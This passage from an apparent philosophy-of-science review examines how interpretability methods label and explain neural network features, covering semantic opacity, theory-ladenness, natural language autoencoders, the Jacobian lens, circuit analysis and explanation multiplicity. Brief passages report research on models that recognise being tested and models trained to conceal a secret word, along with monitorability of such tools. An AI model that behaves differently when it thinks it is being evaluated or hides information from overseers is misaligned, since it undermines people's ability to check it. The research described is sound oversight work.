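A case from particle physics shows that labelling a feature can depend on already having the right concept. Physicists often calculate a quantity called invariant mass from the particles they detect, because a bump in its distribution can reveal a new particle. Chang and colleagues (2018) had a network that could distinguish a simulated new particle from ordinary events. When they reweighted the data to flatten the distribution of invariant mass, the network began to fail. It had apparently been using invariant mass, though no one had given it that quantity.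 Boge and de Regt doubt that anyone who lacked the concept of invariant mass would have noticed what information was missing.

### Semantic opacity

In *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), the philosopher Kieval considers what happens when scientists don't already have the right concept. The paper focuses on unsupervised models, which are trained to find structure in data without being given correct answers. Kieval uses "semantic opacity" only for cases where translating a model's output into scientific concepts requires theory about the domain under study. Facchini and Termine use the term more broadly.

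Suppose biologists use such a model to analyze gene activity in cells from a little-studied tissue, and it sorts the cells into six groups.

1. The model's output is a group number for each cell. By itself this says nothing about biology.
2. To learn something about the tissue, the biologists must translate the groups into biological concepts, for example by concluding that there are six types of cell.
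3. To justify that translation, they must know which differences in gene activity distinguish types of cell, and which reflect a cell's age or how the laboratory handled it.
4. That knowledge is part of a theory of the tissue's cells, which is what they hoped to get from the model.

Kieval thinks the problem is especially likely in exploratory research, where theory gives experiments little guidance. Kieval also argues that techniques for making models more interpretable are not well suited to solving it. In the example, such a technique might reveal which genes separate group three from group four, but the biologists would still have to decide whether the difference makes the groups separate types.

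The biologists may still be able to interpret the feature. They may know enough about ageing in other tissues to rule out age as the explanation, and they can run another experiment to check for effects of handling. Boge and Mosig argue more hopefully in *Put it to the Test* that the outputs of explanation methods can help scientists achieve genuine understanding when suitably embedded in research. Their view is compatible with the argument above, because the surrounding research supplies the knowledge that the model's output lacks. Semantic opacity is therefore a stronger objection to explanation by inspection than to using machine learning in science.

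### Concepts that scientists may lack

Boge and de Regt worry about a bigger gap, in which the network has a useful concept that no scientist has. On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a model based on a theory they know how to use, and theories rely on concepts. A network that organised the data by unfamiliar concepts could therefore lead physicists to a discovery they didn't understand. Boge and de Regt assume for the sake of argument that networks have concepts, though Boge has argued elsewhere that networks may only emulate acquiring them.

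There is some evidence that networks can learn scientific concepts without being given them. Iten and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum, forcing the information through a layer with only a few units. These units came to represent the two constants in the pendulum's equation, for springiness and damping. In a similar network given the positions of the sun and planets as seen from Earth, the units came to represent angles in a sun-centred system.

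In these cases, however, the researchers recognised the concepts because physics already had them. A layer that had found an unfamiliar but equally useful quantity might have looked like a failure. So the successes show that networks can find good concepts unaided, but we can't tell from them how often networks find concepts that people lack. Boge and de Regt present such concepts as a serious possibility, not as something physicists have already observed.

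Following the computation wouldn't necessarily help put a feature into words. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) points out that even easily explained computations may be hard to relate to the concepts experts use.

### Whether machine learning is free of theory

Naming a model's features would be less of a problem if scientific concepts had shaped the model from the start, but philosophers disagree about how much such concepts shape models. Some commentators have claimed that machine learning lets scientists draw conclusions directly from data, without theory. Andrews argues that this is impossible, counting any domain knowledge or way of conceptualising the phenomena as "theory".

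Andrews's main argument is that machine learning is a form of induction, which means drawing general conclusions from limited observations. Observations alone never justify such a conclusion, so both people and learning algorithms need assumptions about how the observed cases relate to the unobserved ones. Andrews supports this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does better than the others when performance is averaged equally over all possible environments. An algorithm can have an advantage only if its assumptions suit its environment.

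The other part of the argument is that the numbers in a dataset have no meaning apart from what people measured and how they interpret it. A trained network's weights are further mathematical representations derived from those numbers. Andrews gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Besides a protein's sequence, it receives information about evolutionarily related sequences and the known structures of similar proteins, all of which depends on biological theory.

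Termine, Ratti and Facchini defend a partly opposing view in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. By "theory" they mean the knowledge of the science in which people use the model, including its laws, background assumptions and vocabulary. They call a step in building a model "theory-indifferent" if people can carry it out without referring to that knowledge, even though the knowledge may sometimes help.

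They contrast machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who can catch the disease (S), people who are infected (I), and people who have recovered or died (R). With each group expressed as a share of the population, the usual equations are

dS/dt = −βSI
dI/dt = βSI − γI
dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how readily the infection spreads and γ how quickly infected people recover or die. Epidemiologists chose these variables and relationships because of what they knew about infection, so every symbol had a meaning before anyone fitted the model. They use data mainly to estimate β and γ.

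People choose a machine-learning algorithm based more on whether the data are images or text than on whether they come from medicine or finance. Termine and colleagues also describe early systems that scored genetic mutations from 0 (neutral) to 1 (cancer-causing). The builders usually chose the cutoff for calling a mutation cancer-causing, such as 0.5, on technical grounds. Termine and colleagues accept that domain theory can still enter a model, which they call theory-infection. This might happen through training labels that follow an established classification of diseases.

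The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The no free lunch theorems show that learning needs some assumptions, but not that these must come from the scientific field being studied. Andrews would count a general preference for smooth curves as theory, but Termine and colleagues would not. Andrews has a stronger case about the work surrounding the algorithm, because someone has to decide what to measure and what to predict.

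Experiments in particle physics also suggest that a method built without domain theory may be fragile. Farina and colleagues (2020) trained a network to reproduce simulated images of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce. A narrow middle layer prevented it from copying each image. The researchers expected it to reproduce unfamiliar jets badly, which would reveal new phenomena without anyone specifying what to look for. It picked out jets from top quarks, even when these made up as much as 10% of the training images.

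Finke and colleagues (2021) reversed the test by training a network on top-quark jets and treating the other jets as anomalies. It did worse than random guessing. Top-quark images are more complex, so the original network had probably succeeded only because simple images are easier to reproduce. Fraser and colleagues (2022) found that different settings worked best for different backgrounds and anomalies, and concluded that researchers can't optimise the method without a particular signal in mind. Boge and de Regt see a trade-off in these results: the less theory such a method uses, the less reliably it works when the data change.

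Both sides agree that scientists need domain knowledge to use a machine-learning model in their science, and interpreting its features is part of that use. If Termine and colleagues are right that building the model requires little domain knowledge, even more of the interpretation remains to be done afterwards. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that machine-constructed features may represent quantities with no clear meaning for scientists in the field. In many scientific models, each variable represents one element of the phenomenon, but a neural network may spread the representation over many units.

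### Features that predict but mean nothing to people

Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence of such features. In one example, researchers added a small amount of carefully chosen noise to a photograph of a panda that a network had classified correctly. People still saw a panda, but the network classified the picture as a gibbon, with more confidence than it had given to the panda. The error could be a simple malfunction, or the noise could have changed a pattern that the network uses and people don't see.

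Ilyas and colleagues tested the second possibility in 2019. They distinguished between how useful a feature is and how robust it is. For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the two properties can be written as

usefulness = E[y f(x)]
robust usefulness = E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)]

where f(x) is the feature's value for image x, E is the average over images, and δ is any change to the image small enough to be allowed. Suppose that a feature has the value +0.2 for every cat (y = +1) and −0.2 for every dog (y = −1). Its usefulness is 0.2. If an allowed change can shift the value by 0.5 in either direction, the robust usefulness is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The feature helps to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, but an adversary can make it point the wrong way.

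Ilyas and colleagues then built a training set in which only the useful, non-robust features remained, and trained a network on it. According to Boge and de Regt, the network performed very well on ordinary images. The non-robust features must therefore also predict the right class in ordinary images, so they can't be accidents of a particular training set.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such features are artefacts or real patterns that people are badly equipped to see. Boge and de Regt relate the question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Before that date, every emerald anyone has observed is both green and grue, so the observations support both descriptions equally, even though "green" seems more natural. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution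 had made certain features seem natural to us. Buckner adds that if science made more progress by tracking features that seem unnatural, even Quine would probably accept them.

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't settle Buckner's question. Success on ordinary test images shows that a pattern extends beyond the training images, but the pattern could still come from the cameras or the way people selected the photographs, if both sets share these. Researchers could test the network on photographs of the same animals taken with different equipment. This would require some knowledge of how photographs come about but no name for the feature, so researchers can gather evidence that a pattern is real before they can say what it is.

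### New words for machine concepts

If a network uses concepts that people lack, describing them in familiar words may hide the difference. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should create new words instead. Their example is a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity roughly tracked whether text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume it matches the human idea. A new name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them to look for differences.

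Their method adds one word, w, to a language model's vocabulary. Inside the model, every word corresponds to a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues train only the new word's embedding, E_w, and leave the rest of the model unchanged:

minimise over E_w: E[L(x, y_c, y_r)]

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is a response that fits its intended meaning, and y_r is one that doesn't. The loss L is lower when the model gives y_c a higher probability relative to y_r. After training, people can use the word in ordinary sentences, and the model behaves exactly as before when they leave it out.

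In the first experiment, Hewitt and colleagues took general instructions and added requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. They replaced "ensure" in these requests with a new word and trained the new word on responses that did or didn't meet the requested length. On the instructions they tested, Google's Gemma model never met the length requirements without the new word, but met them much more often with it.

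In the second experiment, on diversity, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of responses to each instruction, each meant to differ from the earlier ones. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make Gemma prefer the latest response in the series to the one before it. They then asked Gemma to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find it within ten guesses with probability 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%. Without the new word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

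Length and diversity are human concepts, so these experiments show that people can teach a model a word. A third experiment tried the reverse. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a new version of "good" on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote effusively. Given the opposite request, it refused to provide unsafe recipes.

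The difference in scores is modest, and the experiment started from a human question about quality. A new word makes an unfamiliar feature easier to study, but people still have to work out what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues had to do this by reading the responses and describing them in words such as "effusive" and "refusal". They acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. They also think people can learn a new concept only if it isn't too far from what they already understand, and cite a study that taught grandmasters chess concepts from a machine.

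Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing language is sufficient because a long enough description could express any concept. They accept that this may be possible but reply that it would be cumbersome, like describing a house every time one wanted to mention it. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it gives less support to the claim in their title, because a long description might still provide understanding.

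### Language models that describe activations

Another approach uses a language model to write the description. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2026, replace the numbered dictionary with English text. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbaliser, takes an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short fragments of text. The second, the reconstructor, reads the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Researchers train both to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two, and measure their success by

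fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 10 and the reconstructor's is 3, the fraction is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction accuracy measures whether the text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. If the verbaliser wrote "harbour" for every activation about tax law, and the reconstructor learned to turn that word back into such an activation, the reconstructions could be excellent even though the text would mislead readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that accurate reconstruction doesn't require the text to be readable or its meaning to be connected to the activation. To encourage such a connection, they first train the verbaliser on summaries,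 written by Claude, of the text leading up to each activation, then penalise it for moving too far from that way of writing.

Experimental evidence also suggests that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high retrieval rate mainly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

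Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. When a Claude model was writing a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's text at the line break indicated a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is much better evidence than accurate reconstruction, because editing the description had the predicted effect on the original model.

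The result of an intervention can still fit several descriptions. The same researchers used the verbaliser to study whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Their measure of this recognition changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would also have changed if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looked or how benchmarks are usually formatted. As in the invented "tonight" example, an investigator would have to think of these other descriptions before testing them.

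Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They examined models already trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and asked a verbaliser to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the altered models. Because the researchers knew the word, they could check that a description was correct as well as useful for reconstruction. But the secret was an existing word, which makes the task easier than describing a new concept.

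### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic avoid using a separate writer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they look for internal representations that would make the model itself likely to say a particular word. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by calculating how small changes to the activations at one layer affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts:

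J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying an activation h by J estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual output step then turns this estimate into a score for every token (a word or part of a word). Ranking the tokens by score shows which ones the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At one point in the sentence, "orange" was the top word across a range of layers, although the model never wrote it. These words also influence what the model reports. When the model was about to name soccer as the sport it had thought of, the researchers replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model answered "rugby".

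However, these representations make up a small part of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation with a combination of a few word directions, usually no more than 25, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations. They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part that such combinations could express, which carried about 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped the first part for that of another concept, the substitute concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

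The part that the lens can put into words thus strongly influences what the model says about a concept, but the rest matters too. In another test, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When the researchers asked it to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear among the lens's top words. It did appear when they asked which part of speech should come next. The model had used the distinction both times, so a search for words could miss a pattern that the model is using.

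The lens is also limited to scoring single tokens in the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to test longer expressions, using the source text and a first token to suggest candidates. This allows more possible names, but they still consist of words the model has already learned.

### Where the label's knowledge comes from

A language model can reduce what an investigator needs to know. Someone who has never heard of the Byzantine Empire could still receive the correct label for the feature that responds to it, but only because the labeller has already learned the concept from human writing. Gurnee and colleagues give a more impressive example, in which a model identifies a protein's biological function from its sequence alone and their lens reveals that function. The words for such functions still come from biology.

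Relying on the labeller's knowledge also creates a risk that a fluent and true description comes from something other than the activations of the model under study. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that verbalisers' descriptions often reflect the verbalisers' own knowledge instead of the studied model's. They also found that someone could solve existing tests of verbalisers using only the conversation the model had seen, without looking at its activations.

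*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which looks for information that a model's activations contain but that the model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who has written an essay in English. To check that the model can't state the answer, the researchers ask it directly in 32 ways. This helps separate what a verbaliser finds in the activations from what anyone could get by questioning the model. Here too, the researchers choose attributes they can already name, because they need to know the right answers.

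A language model can still combine familiar words into a description that nobody has written before, just as "speeches praising someone in front of an audience" describes a feature that has no single name. People could test such a description on new inputs even if they had never had the idea themselves. But none of these experiments shows a language model correctly describing a concept that people lacked. One test would be to train a labeller only on text from before a scientific discovery and see whether it could describe a feature that scientists learned to recognise afterwards.

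## Working out what the network computes

A label describes what a feature responds to. To explain an output, researchers must also find out how the network combines its features, and the case for inspection is strongest here. The pneumonia researchers couldn't withhold intensive care from half the asthmatics to see how many died, but someone studying the model can delete the asthma term, rerun the model on the same patients' data and see exactly which predictions change. Researchers can therefore test a causal claim about the model, such as that a certain unit lowers the predicted risk, without knowing what causes what outside it.

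### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation means removing part of a network to see what difference it makes. In the small stairwell-lamp network, for example, the output is h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two hidden units. Suppose a researcher wants to know what h₂ does.

1. The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1. The activations are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 0.
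2. The researcher runs it again but sets h₂ to 0. The output is now 2.
3. The researcher repeats this with the inputs 1 and 0. Here h₂ was already 0, so the output stays at 1.

The unit h₂ therefore matters only when both inputs are 1, when it stops the output from rising to 2.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input. The researcher runs the network on 1 and 1, records h₂ = 1, then runs it on 1 and 0 with that value in place of the usual 0. The output falls from 1 to −1. The network now responds partly as if both inputs were 1, which is evidence that h₂ carries information about whether both inputs are 1.

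The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the activations they had on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they contributed to the preference without determining which capital the model preferred. The zeroing test alone could have led a researcher to conclude that these neurons held the name of the capital.

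Zeroing these neurons did weaken the answer, and testing this required no knowledge of geography. Finding out what the neurons contributed required another experiment, which someone had to think of.

### Addition on a clock

The best-known complete account of a network's computation is for a task much simpler than diagnosis. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that do modular addition, the way people add hours on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and the clock starts again after 12.

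The same sum works with angles. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. Together they make 450°, and taking away a full turn of 360° leaves 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine. It can then combine two angles with the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 210° and 240°, the cosines are about −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and about −0.87. The identities give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°. To pick an answer, the network scores each hour by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle for that hour. Three o'clock gets cos 0° = 1, two and four o'clock get 0.87, and nine o'clock gets −1.

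The main network in the study added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right, but took roughly 10,000 passes through the training data to learn to add the other pairs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours almost as much, 0.998. The network avoided this problem by using five clocks at once. Each extra hour moved their hands 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far as on an ordinary 113-hour clock. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, so if all five counted equally, its total would be 5, while each number next to it would total about −2.

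Nanda and colleagues recognised this method using the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. When they applied it to the weights encoding the input numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. They then looked for the rest of the algorithm. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and 433 of the 512 hidden units largely followed a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the network's error, whereas removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

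The explanation also helped them learn something new about training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them, and found that the clock method started to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network could add unfamiliar pairs. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the answers the network had memorised.

This detailed explanation of the model required no knowledge of causes in the world. Unlike the asthma rule, it also left no question about why the pattern holds, because addition has no cause outside the model. But the researchers already knew that the task was modular addition, and they knew enough trigonometry and Fourier analysis to recognise the waves.

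A later case shows that interpreting a network depends on choosing the right mathematics. Researchers studying networks that multiply numbers on such a clock found that the weights contained nearly all frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this impression came from using a Fourier transform suited to addition.

The alternative is easiest to see on a clock with seven hours. The powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 after division by 7, so every number from 1 to 6 corresponds to a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents to get 3⁵, and read off 5, which is the remainder of 12. Multiplying on the seven-hour clock is thus equivalent to adding exponents on a six-hour clock. Under a transform suited to this structure, the network's weights again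 contained only a few frequencies. The weights had been open to inspection all along, but they looked disorderly until someone applied a suitable transform.

Researchers also cannot assume that another network will use the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

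### Three accounts of shuffling

Researchers who know the relevant mathematics can still disagree about what a network does, as they did over a task closely related to modular addition. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output that single one. Mathematicians call such a system of operations a group, and the turns of a clock hand form another.

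Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A five-by-five grid of zeros and ones can record where each card goes in a shuffle of five cards. Multiplying two of these grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. The sum of the numbers on a grid's diagonal, called its trace, is the number of cards that stay where they were.

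On this account, the network turns both shuffles into matrices and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it then computes the trace of the matrix for doing both shuffles and then undoing the candidate. Undoing the right answer puts every card back in its place, which gives the highest possible trace. The clock method is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

The most closely studied network contained two kinds of matrices. One was a more compact version of the grid, and the other recorded only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The scores from these matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the rest did not change the network's error.

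Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each shuffle's contribution to a hidden unit took one of only a few values, depending on which of several sets, called cosets, the shuffle belonged to. For example, all the shuffles that move the first card to the fifth position form a coset.

Suppose a unit tracks whether the combined shuffle moves the first card to the fifth position. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it leaves that card. The second contributes the opposite of one of these values, depending on which position it would move into fifth place. If the two positions match, the contributions cancel and the card ends up fifth. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. Since a hidden unit turns negative sums into zero, the network needs a second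 unit with the signs reversed, so that one of the two is active whenever the first card does not end up fifth. With a pair of units for each of the 25 combinations of card and position, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions, but they still concluded from the disagreement that being confident about an interpretation is very hard, even in such a simple and well-understood setting.

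In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units combine. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't worked out how the hidden units multiply the matrices. The coset account was compatible with many different weights, some of which would perform badly. Wu and colleagues found a structure both teams had missed, in which the network's matrices rearrange a small set of arrows (five in the most common case) and each unit compares a pair of them. They proved that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when the weights fit both earlier descriptions.

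Their account also explained why networks learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size, which nobody had understood. The common kind can work with five arrows, which takes 5² = 25 units, while the rare kind needs at least ten arrows, and so at least 10² = 100 units.

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than an intervention. They reasoned that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove it is accurate without trying every input. They wrote a program that uses a proposed explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates how far the real one could differ from it. If the explanation is poor, the program can guarantee little or nothing about the real network's accuracy.

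Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine shuffles of five cards. A program based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took about a third as long as trying every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which departed from the explanation, for example because some pairs of arrows had no unit. A program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only weak evidence against the account, since they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof.

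They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't explain, and the results still supported that account. An intervention can refute an explanation, but a favourable result may be weak evidence if a wrong explanation would also pass the test.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had raised a similar worry about neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, down to its individual transistors. They could record everything it did while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then applied standard methods for studying brains.

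One method was to disable a transistor and see which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but they served basic operations like addition, which that game happened to need in a particular way. Another method summarised the activity of the whole chip as a few patterns and recovered some real signals, including the clock that keeps its parts in step. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

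The study shows that complete data and unlimited experiments don't guarantee an explanation. Engineers can still explain the chip, because they can read the same wiring as adders, registers and control logic, concepts they know from designing such chips. Nanda and colleagues likewise already had the mathematics they needed to explain the clock. The analogy is weaker for a network that has learned an unfamiliar pattern. Nobody designed its parts, so there may be no established concepts for them and no blueprint to check an answer against.

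### Counting the explanations that fit

The microprocessor's designers knew the correct account of how it worked. Researchers often assume that a trained network also has one correct account. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual standards can single it out. This question, called identifiability, also arises when two sparse autoencoders find different features in the same model.

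Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the same function as the stairwell lamp. This function, called XOR, outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could enumerate possible explanations instead of stopping at the first one that worked.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that might be the mechanism. To test each part, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the part still computed XOR. 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fit its activations. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

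Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. For each candidate algorithm, they tried to match its intermediate steps to groups of units. They then changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tested two algorithms and found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

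As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, though not to one, and the reduction levelled off after four functions.

Méloux and colleagues knew the network's weights exactly, so these counts reflect doubt only about which simpler description to give of its calculation. A circuit tested in isolation may behave differently in the intact network, but this problem doesn't affect the 159 matches, which the team tested by intervening on the whole network. A more serious limitation is that XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the small amounts of noise added to them, so there are few inputs on which two explanations could differ. Méloux and colleagues also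 found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers were also very small, and the team couldn't enumerate the circuits in the rest of the network.

More recently, researchers have looked for the same problem in language models. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as a riddle that requires getting from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. In three models with one to two billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

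A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change one model's preference, while the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons, and either could change the preference alone. These cases were more frequent when the model was unsure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

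Two separate subsets of neurons that can each change an answer may both belong in a single explanation, rather than supporting two rival ones. The correct explanation of how a plane can fly on either of its engines, for example, includes both engines. But Yavuz's result does count against presenting one effective group of neurons as *the* mechanism.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how much a circuit depends on the person looking for it. GPT-2 small can complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers have proposed many procedures for finding the circuit responsible, which differ in choices such as what to replace the removed activations with, how to measure the effect, and how large the circuit should be. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published options, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit.

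The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale wanted to know whether companies could use such findings in the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires, so he converted each circuit into a short standard statement about where the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, was that the behaviour arises in a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it arises in a sparse circuit in the late layers.

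Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only their location, the disagreement rate fell to 27%. At a given size, the circuits also agreed more than random ones would, so the procedures find something. The study covers only one model and one task, and some procedures may be worse than others at finding the mechanism. But a company that has to choose a procedure today can't tell from the published options which analysis to believe.

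### Whether several explanations are a problem

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. If two accounts of the lamp network predict the same output after every change anyone wants to make, it may not matter which one an engineer uses.

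Several explanations can also be true at once. A physicist can derive the motion of a planet from forces or from energy and get the same predictions. The clock account and the matrix account of modular addition are compatible in a stronger sense, because rotating a clock hand is an example of multiplying by a matrix. Wu and colleagues likewise showed that two apparently conflicting accounts of shuffling each described part of a single structure.

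Méloux and colleagues tried to rule out such easy reconciliations by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of simplification. They counted explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different places. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

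The pragmatic reply works best when people know in advance how they will use the explanation. Suppose two accounts of a pneumonia network agree on every patient in the records, but only one implies that the network would score pregnant asthmatics as low-risk. A hospital can't treat these accounts as interchangeable. It can find out which one is wrong if it can construct a record for such a patient and run the network on it. Multiple explanations are therefore less worrying when people can think of cases where the explanations differ, which is hardest when the pattern is unfamiliar.

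### Páez's dilemma

The philosopher Andrés Páez doubts that neural networks have scientific explanations at all. He argues against a 2021 paper by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who hold that complexity never makes something inexplicable. They think one can explain why a network classified an image as it did by listing the network's weights, its structure and the input, from which the output follows.

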